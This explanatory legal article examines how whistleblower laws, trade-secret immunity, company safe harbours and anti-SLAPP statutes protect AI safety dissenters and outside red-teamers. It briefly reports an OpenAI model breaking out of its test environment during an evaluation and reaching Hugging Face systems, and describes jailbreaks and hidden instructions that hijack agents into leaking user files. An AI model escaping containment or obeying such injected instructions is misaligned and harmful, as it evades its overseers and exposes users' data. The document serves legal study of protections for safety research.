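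The directive gives whistleblowers more protection against lawsuits than the American laws do. If a company sues a whistleblower for defamation, breach of confidence or disclosing trade secrets, she can ask the court to dismiss the case because she had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was necessary to reveal a breach. She can sometimes also go to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public faced an imminent danger. No employment contract or arbitration clause can waive her rights.

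The directive requires legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases under existing EU rules, but leaves most other financial help to member states. A researcher in Paris or Dublin could benefit from these protections, but one in San Francisco who sent a report to Brussels would probably struggle to persuade a Californian arbitrator to apply them.

### A warning about a danger that breaks no law

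Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example of a danger a researcher might want to report. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an OpenAI researcher in California had foreseen this, warned a government agency and lost her job.

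SB 53 would protect her only if she worked on safety incidents and had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. A break-in at one company might do serious harm without approaching $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee and has no such threshold, but she must reasonably believe she is reporting a violation of law. In New York, she could sue under a state law that also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

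Grassley's bill would suit her case well if Congress passed it, because she would have gone to the government about a specific danger and wouldn't have to identify a law that OpenAI had broken.

She may have one more argument under existing law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's framework had promised to contain models under test and OpenAI had ignored that promise, she could report a violation of SB 53 itself. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, so the engineer who worked on the model's speed could use this argument too. As legislators write more rules for AI developers, fewer dangers will be entirely lawful. But a researcher has to decide before a court has tested the argument, and a company can write its framework vaguely.

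The European rules could work similarly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach even if nobody has been harmed yet.

Employees of listed companies can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects those who report fraud against shareholders and provides for legal fees. Anthropic's staff became more clearly covered when the company listed in November 2026. The Act would help someone who reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who simply thought the model was too dangerous to release.

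### The safety executive OpenAI dismissed

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had committed "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who report both accounts, write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

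SB 53 would probably not help her, because harm to children from sexual content isn't the kind of single catastrophic incident the law describes. She would have a better chance under section 1102.5 if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would violate a law, such as one protecting children, and had told a manager so. A general objection that the product was unwise would not be enough. Grassley's bill might cover her concern as a danger to public health or safety, but it was not law when she lost her job.

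If section 1102.5 did apply, the rules on proof would favour her more than Sayidali and colleagues' remark suggests. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason, as OpenAI has. She would then have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. If she did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

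But getting to that stage would be expensive. The two sides disagree about what happened between her and a colleague and why her managers acted as they did, so the case would probably survive a motion to dismiss and go into discovery. OpenAI's lawyers would question her about the alleged discrimination, perhaps in public. She would get a fee award only after all of this, and only if a jury believed her.

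A senior executive can probably afford more of that process than a junior researcher. The executive's high salary would also increase her damages, which might attract a contingency lawyer.

### Trade-secret immunity

A dissenter who reports wrongdoing often needs to hand over documents, and her employer may call them trade secrets. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code has given her immunity from liability under any federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public can't read.

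A researcher can therefore show her own lawyer the internal test results and ask whether they reveal anything illegal. This is one of the most useful protections at the start of a dispute, and she may have to pay for only a few hours of the lawyer's time.

The immunity doesn't cover giving documents to a newspaper, a campaign group or a friend at another laboratory. It also doesn't clearly cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, because the disclosure must be made to report or investigate a suspected violation. Its text covers only trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine report to the authorities. The immunity does not excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open.

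Section 1833(b) can also fail to end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case under the section. The judge refused because the court did not yet have enough facts to decide whether he had met its conditions, such as what he had taken and what he planned to do with it. He therefore had to keep paying for a defence that might eventually succeed.

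Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. If a company doesn't, it can't recover punitive damages or its legal fees from the employee or contractor under the federal trade-secrets statute. That reduces what they could owe after losing, but it doesn't cover their own legal fees.

### How Meta's severance agreement avoided most of these laws

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a policy director at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She then signed a severance agreement, and Meta says she received $780,000. The agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and sent disputes to arbitration. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused senior executives of sexual harassment and other misconduct.

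Meta first wrote to Wynn-Williams's publisher, Macmillan, on 6 March, threatening a defamation claim. The next day it began an emergency arbitration against her under the severance agreement, according to her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). This helped Meta a great deal, because it no longer had to address whether the book was true, as it would have in a defamation case. A true criticism can breach a non-disparagement clause as easily as a false one.

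She did not attend the hearing on 11 March. Her lawyers say Meta sent notice only to an old email address from her 2017 contact card, although it had her current one. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled for Meta the next day. He ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop making critical comments and retract earlier ones, but he did not order Macmillan to do anything. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that Macmillan had argued it wasn't bound by an agreement it hadn't signed. The book became a bestseller.

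The arbitrator had not decided whether the book was accurate, but Meta said the ruling showed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published" and accused her of hiding the project to avoid normal fact-checking (Fortune, 2025). Meta's argument about the contract is stronger, because she accepted a large sum in return for promises, and companies would have less reason to offer such payments if former employees could keep the money and ignore the terms.

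#### What she could owe

Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus other damages and her earnings from the book. Sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than her severance payment, and a critical memoir could contain many more disparaging remarks than that. In March 2026, Meta also asked for a $1,500 penalty for each alleged violation of the emergency order, plus its legal fees. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026) describes the total as "untold millions of dollars" that she does not have.

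The order has also reduced her income. She earns part of her living from public speaking, and says organisers have withdrawn or scaled back invitations. In May 2026 she sat in silence through her own panel at the Hay Festival, a British literary event, because she feared that anything she said would count against her. Meta asked for further penalties anyway, arguing that the publicity had increased sales of the book.

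#### Why the whistleblower laws didn't stop it

Besides writing the book, she filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and another with the Department of Justice in March 2025, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. Whistleblower laws can protect reports like these but generally don't protect a memoir, so Meta could pursue her over the book without challenging her official reports.

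When the emergency arbitrator refused to lift his order, he suggested that she could not talk informally with American or European legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. Her lawyers say the severance agreement also barred her from receiving money from claims that government agencies brought on her behalf, a term they call illegal. If that term were enforceable, it could take away the rewards that make it possible to hire a contingency lawyer.

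Section 2802 does not help her either, because the claim comes from her former employer. California has since limited severance agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work, but the limits apply only to agreements signed from 2022 onwards and would not cover statements about a danger that is lawful. In 2024, OpenAI promised not to enforce its non-disparagement terms, after departing staff such as Daniel Kokotajlo had risked losing their equity. Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose the terms, and that other AI companies could still use similar ones.

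#### The case in December 2026

On 25 June 2026, she sued Meta in federal court in Northern California to overturn the emergency order and stop the arbitration, as Ortutay (2026) reports. Her first main argument is that the order is an unconstitutional restraint on speech that no court could have issued, and that the arbitration rules gave Gowen no more power than a court. Her second relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people avoid arbitration agreements made before a dispute about sexual harassment arose.

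The second argument depends partly on when the dispute began. Her lawyers say it began with her recent disclosures, about eight years after she signed. Meta could reply that the alleged harassment happened before the agreement, so she signed knowing what she was giving up. An AI safety researcher with a similar contract usually couldn't make this argument, because her dispute would be about a model. She would have to rely on the free-speech argument, or on Congress passing a law like Grassley's. Such a law would override arbitration clauses for the reports it protects, but it still wouldn't cover a book.

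A judge heard both sides in August, when Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate by accepting the money, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The arbitrator now handling the case had scheduled a full hearing for October. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still living under the order, which had by then lasted almost 21 months. Meta had obtained it within five days of asking. The article also quoted an essay from the previous week in which she wrote about the possibility of being "crushed and bankrupted".

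## Safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI models

Whistleblower laws mostly protect a company's own workers, so they do little for researchers who test its models from outside. These researchers depend more on safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or punish people who follow stated rules. Unlike indemnification, a safe harbour pays nothing if a third party sues a researcher over their work.

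### What an outside tester risks

Much safety testing consists of trying to make a model misbehave. Researchers write jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business customers contains the same ban.

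A company can sue for breach of these terms, but it is more likely to suspend the researcher's account, which creates no legal bill but can end a project. Users can appeal a suspension to OpenAI's support team, but OpenAI's terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year. A researcher who lost months of work to a mistaken suspension could therefore recover very little.

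The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, is one of two federal laws that add to the risk. It allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them. That should help a researcher who only types prompts into her own account, but she faces more risk if her prompts cause an AI agent to access other people's files.

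Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. A company might argue that its safety filters are such controls. That argument fits jailbreaks poorly, because a jailbreak usually changes what a model writes rather than unlocking a copyrighted work, but a researcher would need a lawyer to respond. The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if a court counted 1,000 successful jailbreak prompts separately, the researcher would ordinarily owe at least $200,000.

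In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, later asked the department how the policy applied to AI. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, the department had issued no further guidance by January 2026, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

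Every three years, the US Copyright Office can recommend temporary exemptions from section 1201 of the DMCA. One already covers good-faith security research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Office refused to recommend another for research into AI "trustworthiness". It reasoned that an exemption wouldn't help because researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. That is a reasonable point about suspended accounts, but it is less reassuring for a researcher threatened with a DMCA claim.

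In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for the repair of medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. It has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

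### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Drawing on their own and colleagues' experience, the 23 researchers report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The researchers concede that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. It therefore can't show how much research the legal risk prevents.

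The first commitment is a legal safe harbour. The company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would bring no DMCA claim over the research, treat it as authorised under the CFAA, and waive any terms of service that restricted it.

The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise her, offer a transparent appeal if it did, and restore her access if she turned out to have acted in good faith. Longpre and his co-authors worried that companies would favour friendly researchers, so they suggested letting universities or nonprofits decide who gets access.

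In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company had listed, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The paper's most important condition for the legal safe harbour was that the company should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A researcher whose findings embarrass a company can't rely much on a promise the company can withdraw if it doubts her motives. Under the proposal, she could justify her conduct in court, but she would still have to pay a lawyer. The paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying" for what companies should do for safety research, but its model wording doesn't commit them to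 paying anyone's costs.

### What the companies promise

Longpre and colleagues also surveyed seven AI companies' policies. In early 2024, the safe harbours they found mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways to break into an account, and left out jailbreaks. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections.

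Under a 2024 version of its rules for bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), OpenAI didn't pay for jailbreaks but offered a safe harbour for "model issues research". In March 2026, it opened a separate bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak a user's data at least half the time (OpenAI 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope except in occasional private campaigns. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so a jailbreak researcher would need to check whether those rules still include the 2024 safe harbour.

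Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 protects people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, as judged by Anthropic in its "sole determination". Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if people follow the rules, and that later changes to the policy won't affect flaws they have already disclosed. But the programme covers only infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email.

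Anthropic invites selected researchers to attack its safeguards through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish a flaw, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty. These programs give researchers clear permission to attack the safeguards, but a researcher who wants to keep control over publication has to work with much weaker assurances.

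The bounty that Google opened for its AI products in October 2025 also excluded jailbreaks. At the time of the 2024 survey, Meta offered a safe harbour only for security research. Researchers could download Llama 2 and test it on their own computers, so they had no account to lose, but Meta could still revoke their right to use the model. The survey did not include xAI. Anyone testing these companies' models should check whether the current policy covers model behaviour as well as security, and who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

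#### Standard terms for the industry

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with their work. The definition of good faith covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety.

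HackerOne's guidance on who should judge a researcher's good faith is close to the 2024 proposal. It advises the company and the researcher to try to agree, and to look to established best practice if they can't. It also advises companies not to withdraw protection retroactively. But the short statement that companies adopt doesn't name an independent judge, and adoption is optional. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, yet under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic itself decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

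### Publishing after the company asks for delay

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in a shared document makes a company's AI agent send the user's files to a stranger. She reports it on 1 March. The company confirms the flaw but keeps asking for more time. On 9 June, 100 days after her report, users are still exposed, and she publishes her findings.

A researcher who published a flaw 91 days after reporting it, without the company's permission, would lose the safe harbour under Anthropic's policy. Researchers must not reveal even the existence of a flaw "until you have received written confirmation from us", and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required researchers to wait for authorisation. OpenAI aimed to give it within 90 days, but researchers had no right to publish if it took longer. The model wording from Longpre and his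 co-authors would protect the researcher if she had agreed the usual 90 days with the company and broke no law by publishing.

HackerOne's statement contains no waiting period, so the answer would depend on how she published. She would have a good argument if she warned users and left out the details an attacker would need. Publishing a complete working exploit would be much harder to defend.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software than it gives outside researchers who test its own. Its policy for those cases lets it publish a flaw if the supplier has not acted "with appropriate diligence" or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. Outside researchers could reasonably ask for the same exceptions.

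A researcher who loses a safe harbour isn't automatically liable, because the company would still have to prove that she broke a contract or a law. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would look weak if she had used only her own accounts and test files. She could also challenge the company's decision about whether she acted in good faith, because California courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly.

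But any of these arguments could be expensive. Say she has the $150,000 in savings and legal bills of about $8,300 a month from the earlier examples. Good faith depends on her motives and on months of messages, so a judge might not decide it on a motion to dismiss. If she won on summary judgment after a year, she would have spent about $100,000. A court can award legal fees to the winner of a section 1201 claim, but for a CFAA or contract claim she would normally have to pay her own fees under the American rule. She might get help from one of the few funds for security researchers.

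A well-drafted safe harbour is most useful before anyone files a lawsuit. If a company has plainly promised not to sue over this kind of research, a researcher's lawyer can answer a threatening letter by quoting the promise. The reply takes a few hours' work and may well persuade the company to back down. It is much less persuasive if the clause includes the words "in our sole determination", which let the company decide whether the promise applies.

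### Why companies want the last word

Attackers can claim to be researchers once caught. OpenAI said its bounty rules were meant to help it tell good-faith hacking from malicious attacks. A company that had promised to let outsiders decide whether a hacker acted in good faith might have to tolerate suspicious activity while those outsiders investigated.

Anthropic says it wants to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. This is a serious reason when the flaw is a universal jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon, because anyone who reads about it might be able to use it. OpenAI's 2024 rules also say that model safety problems are often not discrete bugs that a company can fix directly, so 90 days may be too short.

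Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour need not protect attackers, because it depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. They have the better argument on who should judge. The danger of publishing a biological jailbreak justifies strict rules on what researchers may release and when, but it doesn't explain why the company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, should have the final say on whether they followed them. If an independent reviewer decided instead, the company could still be allowed to block an account immediately while the review took place.

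### When someone else sues

A company can give permission only for its own systems. This is a bigger limitation for tests of AI agents, which work through other companies' websites and software. If a researcher's test causes an agent to flood a travel website with bookings, the website's owner could sue her, because the AI company's safe harbour would not bind the owner. Under HackerOne's terms, the AI company would only have to "take steps to make known" that she had acted in good faith, and only if she asked and the company had the information. That might help her defence but wouldn't cover her legal fees.

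GitHub, the software-hosting company, goes a little further in its bounty terms. It won't give a researcher's identity to a third party without her written permission, which at least makes her harder to sue. It also describes research covered by its policy as authorised under both the CFAA and the DMCA.

Company safe harbours don't bind prosecutors either. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does, whatever her motive. Permission to test a model also doesn't clearly protect her from a defamation claim over her published findings.

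#### Who indemnifies whom

An AI company could indemnify outside testers against third-party claims, but OpenAI's standard terms of use require organisations to indemnify OpenAI instead. This duty covers claims arising from the organisation's use of the service, including lawyers' fees, and doesn't apply to individuals.

Suppose a small nonprofit tests ChatGPT's agent, and the agent emails a stranger's medical records to the wrong person. The stranger sues OpenAI, which spends $200,000 on its defence. Under its terms, OpenAI could ask the nonprofit to repay that money, even though the test exposed a fault in OpenAI's product. The nonprofit might argue that the claim did not arise from its use of the service, or that the law limits how far the terms apply, but it would have to pay its own lawyers to do so.

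Companies also commission tests directly. OpenAI selects and vets members of its red-teaming network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators who do larger projects usually negotiate private contracts, and they should make sure that any indemnity protects them, with the developer agreeing to pay for third-party claims that result from authorised testing and to advance the legal costs. The contract should also override the indemnity in the developer's standard terms, which the evaluator may have accepted just by opening an account.

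## Anti-SLAPP laws: early dismissal and recovery of fees

An outside critic of an AI company usually has no indemnification contract, no directors' insurance and no safe harbour that covers what she publishes. If the company sues her over a report or an interview, her best protection is probably an anti-SLAPP law, which can get the case dismissed within months and make the company pay her legal fees. Congress has never passed one, so her protection depends on state law and on which court hears the case. California's law is one of the strongest.

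### How California's motion works

Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16*, a defendant can ask the judge to throw out some or all of the claims against her by filing a special motion to strike. She has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file it, or longer if the judge agrees. The court should hold a hearing within 30 days of the motion unless its calendar is too crowded.

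The defendant must first show that a claim arises from her exercise of free speech or the right to petition the government on a public issue. The statute covers statements to a legislature or court, statements about an issue an official body is considering, public statements on a matter of public interest, and other conduct that furthers free speech on such a matter. Testimony on an AI bill and a blog post about a model's failures would both qualify.

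The company must then show a probability that it will win the claim. California courts require only "minimal merit" for this, not better than even odds. The judge reads the complaint and both sides' sworn statements without deciding which witnesses to believe. The judge lets the claim proceed if the company offers evidence that would justify a verdict in its favour, and strikes it if the company offers no evidence on an essential point, such as whether the critic's statement was false.

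When the defendant files the motion, discovery stops until the court rules, although the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. This postpones the biggest bills, which helps a defendant with limited savings.

A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to recover her legal fees for it. The judge can reduce an excessive bill, or refuse the fees if the request is unreasonable. A defendant who loses pays the company's fees only if her motion was frivolous or she filed it solely to cause delay. Either side can appeal immediately, and an appeal by the defendant generally pauses the disputed claims.

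The motion also applies to counterclaims. If an employee sues over her dismissal and her employer countersues her for something she told a newspaper, she can ask the judge to strike the countersuit.

### Who pays for the first months

Suppose an AI company sues a critic for defamation in a California state court. Like the dissenter in the earlier examples, she has $150,000 in savings and pays her lawyers about $8,300 a month. Her motion takes six months, costs $50,000 and has a 60% chance of success. (The last three figures are invented.)

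If she wins, she has $100,000 left on the day of the ruling, and the company owes her the $50,000 she spent. If it appeals, she might spend another $40,000 and fall to $60,000, but she would remain solvent until she recovers the whole $90,000.

If she loses the motion, she has $100,000 left and still has to defend the whole case. If none of the work on the motion is useful later, the main defence will still cost $200,000 over two years. Her money would run out in month 18, as it would have without the motion, but a year of litigation would remain instead of six months. An immediate appeal would cost another $40,000, leaving enough for only about seven months of the main case.

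The motion is still a good bet. Suppose her overall chance of defeating the lawsuit is 90%, as before, made up of a 60% chance of winning the motion and a 30% chance of losing it but winning later. She bears $250,000 in legal fees only if she loses the motion, and owes the $500,000 judgment only if she loses the case:

$$0.40 \times \$250{,}000 + 0.10 \times \$500{,}000 = \$150{,}000$$

Her expected cost without the motion was $250,000. But she has to pay the first $50,000 herself unless an insurer or donor helps, or her lawyer agrees to wait for payment.

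The California Supreme Court said in *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001) that the fee rule should encourage lawyers to represent people who can't afford to pay. A lawyer who relies on the fee award for payment and has a 60% chance of receiving $50,000 would get $30,000 on average. To break even, the lawyer would need the judge to increase the award to about $83,000. *Ketchum* allows increases for that kind of risk but doesn't guarantee them. Losing the motion would also leave the client with a two-year case to defend and no fee award to offer the lawyer.

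The $50,000 award is trivial to a large AI company and probably wouldn't deter it. Losing the case early, before it can search the critic's files or question her under oath, may deter it more.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit with British and American arms that publishes research on hate speech and misinformation. In February 2023 it reported that Twitter stood to earn up to $19 million a year in advertising from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company. Musk renamed Twitter X, and in July 2023 X sued. (Musk's AI company xAI bought X in 2025.)

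X sued over how CCDH had obtained its data rather than for defamation, so it didn't have to prove that CCDH's reports were false. CCDH had scraped posts, or copied them automatically with a tool, which X's terms of service prohibited. X also alleged that CCDH had used another organisation's login to reach X's data through Brandwatch, a social media analysis company. X said that advertisers had left because of the reports, and claimed "at least tens of millions of dollars".

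In 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, almost eight months after X filed it.

| X's claim | Conduct | Did section 425.16 apply? | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraping posts | Yes | X's losses came from the report, and CCDH could not have foreseen them when it accepted the terms |
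| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Using the Brandwatch login | No, because the claim was federal | X showed no technological harm, such as corrupted files |
| Interfering with a contract, and inducing a breach of it | Using the Brandwatch login | Yes | CCDH didn't cause Brandwatch's security failure, and X's losses came from speech |

X argued that section 425.16 did not apply because the suit was over data, not speech. Breyer disagreed because collecting data for a public report is newsgathering, which California courts treat as protected activity. Whether CCDH broke a contract in the process was a question for the second part of the test. X had also conceded at the hearing that it alleged no losses from the scraping alone.

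That concession seriously weakened the contract claim. A company can recover indirect losses from a breach of contract only if the other side could have foreseen them when it made the agreement. CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, when it could hardly have foreseen that Musk would buy the company, reinstate the banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about them. The First Amendment also stops companies from using a contract claim to recover for damage to their reputation without meeting the strict requirements of defamation law.

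X asked to rewrite its contract claim. Breyer refused, partly because he suspected that X's motive was "forcing CCDH to spend more time and money defending itself".

#### How much the ruling helps AI critics

The ruling's reasoning gives AI researchers less protection than CCDH suggested when it said the ruling would "resonate throughout Silicon Valley and beyond" (Axios, *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge*, 2024). The judge did not decide whether scraping had broken the contract, or whether a company may enforce a scraping ban against public-interest research. He also wrote that "the law does not bar big companies from suing small nonprofits".

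A researcher who opens an account with an AI company to publish its model's failures could foresee that customers might leave, so the First Amendment argument would help her much more than the argument about 2019. The company could still claim costs that don't depend on what she published, such as computing power or staff time, but these would usually be far smaller than lost revenue. It could also write a fixed sum for damages into its terms. In November 2024, X set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses beyond its limit.

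Section 425.16 was also less decisive than it looks. Breyer tested every claim under the ordinary federal standard for a motion to dismiss, so CCDH would probably have won without the statute. The statute added a right to recover its fees for defeating the three state-law claims, but not the CFAA claim.

#### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It argued that CCDH was an activist organisation that had taken the data to damage X's business, not to report news (MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). CCDH replied that the lawsuit was about its critical reports, however X labelled its claims (MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*).

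The digital-rights group EFF (2024), with the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked the Ninth Circuit to go further than the judge had. They argued in their brief that California's public policy voids a contract term that chills speech on matters of public interest. If the court agreed, its ruling would help anyone who breaks an AI company's terms of service by testing a model, even if the company could prove its losses.

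At the appeal hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after CCDH won. A critic with $150,000 could afford the six-month motion in the calculation above but might struggle to pay for an appeal this long.

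### Why the choice of court matters

A company can bring a defamation or contract claim in federal court if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, they would normally have to sue a Californian critic for defamation in state court, where section 425.16 applies in full. Either company could sue a New Yorker in federal court, and could sue a critic from any state in federal court by adding a federal claim under the CFAA or the trade-secrets statute.

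| | California state court | Federal court in California | Federal court in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a special motion? | Yes | Yes, against state-law claims | No |
| Discovery | Stops when the defendant files | Usually continues if the motion disputes the facts | Follows the ordinary federal rules |
| Appeal if the defendant loses the motion | Immediately | Normally after the final judgment | Does not arise |
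| Fees if the defendant wins the motion | The plaintiff pays | The plaintiff pays | Does not arise |

#### The pizza shop case

In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit ended the right to appeal immediately when an anti-SLAPP motion is denied. In that case, a San Diego pizza shop accused the owner of a marketing firm, Gopher Media, of paying his staff to post more than 100 negative reviews. Gopher Media filed an anti-SLAPP motion, lost, and appealed at once, as a 2003 Ninth Circuit decision had allowed.

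All eleven judges agreed to dismiss the appeal in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025). Chief Judge Murguia's opinion overruled the 2003 decision, reasoning that an anti-SLAPP ruling overlaps too much with the merits of a case to justify a separate appeal. A defendant can still appeal after the final judgment, and can recover the fees for that appeal if she wins it. A trial judge can also permit an earlier appeal on an important legal question.

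An appeal after final judgment is little help to someone who can't afford to get that far. If a federal judge wrongly denied her motion, the critic in the calculation above would run out of money in month 18, about a year before she could appeal. Murguia recognised that making people defend a meritless lawsuit through trial may be unfair, but didn't think this justified an immediate appeal in every case.

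She also assumed, without deciding, that section 425.16 applies in federal court. Four of the eleven judges would have held that it doesn't, because federal courts have their own procedures for dismissing weak claims. Two others replied that the right to fees is a substantive protection that no federal rule replaces, and that without it companies would choose federal court to avoid paying. The other five took no position, so a later case could end the protection in federal courts across the West.

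Less than a week after *Gopher Media*, the Federal Circuit, which hears most patent appeals, allowed immediate appeals under the same California statute. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* notes that the Federal Circuit relied on the 2003 decision and seemed unaware that the Ninth Circuit had just overruled it. Few lawsuits against critics would reach the Federal Circuit.

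#### Texas and the other federal courts

In *Klocke v. Watson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused to apply the Texas anti-SLAPP law in federal court. The law requires a plaintiff to produce evidence early in a case. The court held that this requirement went beyond the federal rules, under which a plaintiff can often proceed to discovery on plausible allegations alone.

Four other federal appeals courts, including those for New York and Washington, D.C., have refused to apply state anti-SLAPP laws, according to *Latest Developments*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. But the appeals court in Boston has applied Maine's law. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

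X's lawsuits show how a company can use these differences. In November 2023 it sued Media Matters, another nonprofit critic, in a federal court in Texas over reports about advertisements beside neo-Nazi posts. The defence was very expensive. A year later, X changed its terms of service to send users' disputes to courts in Texas.

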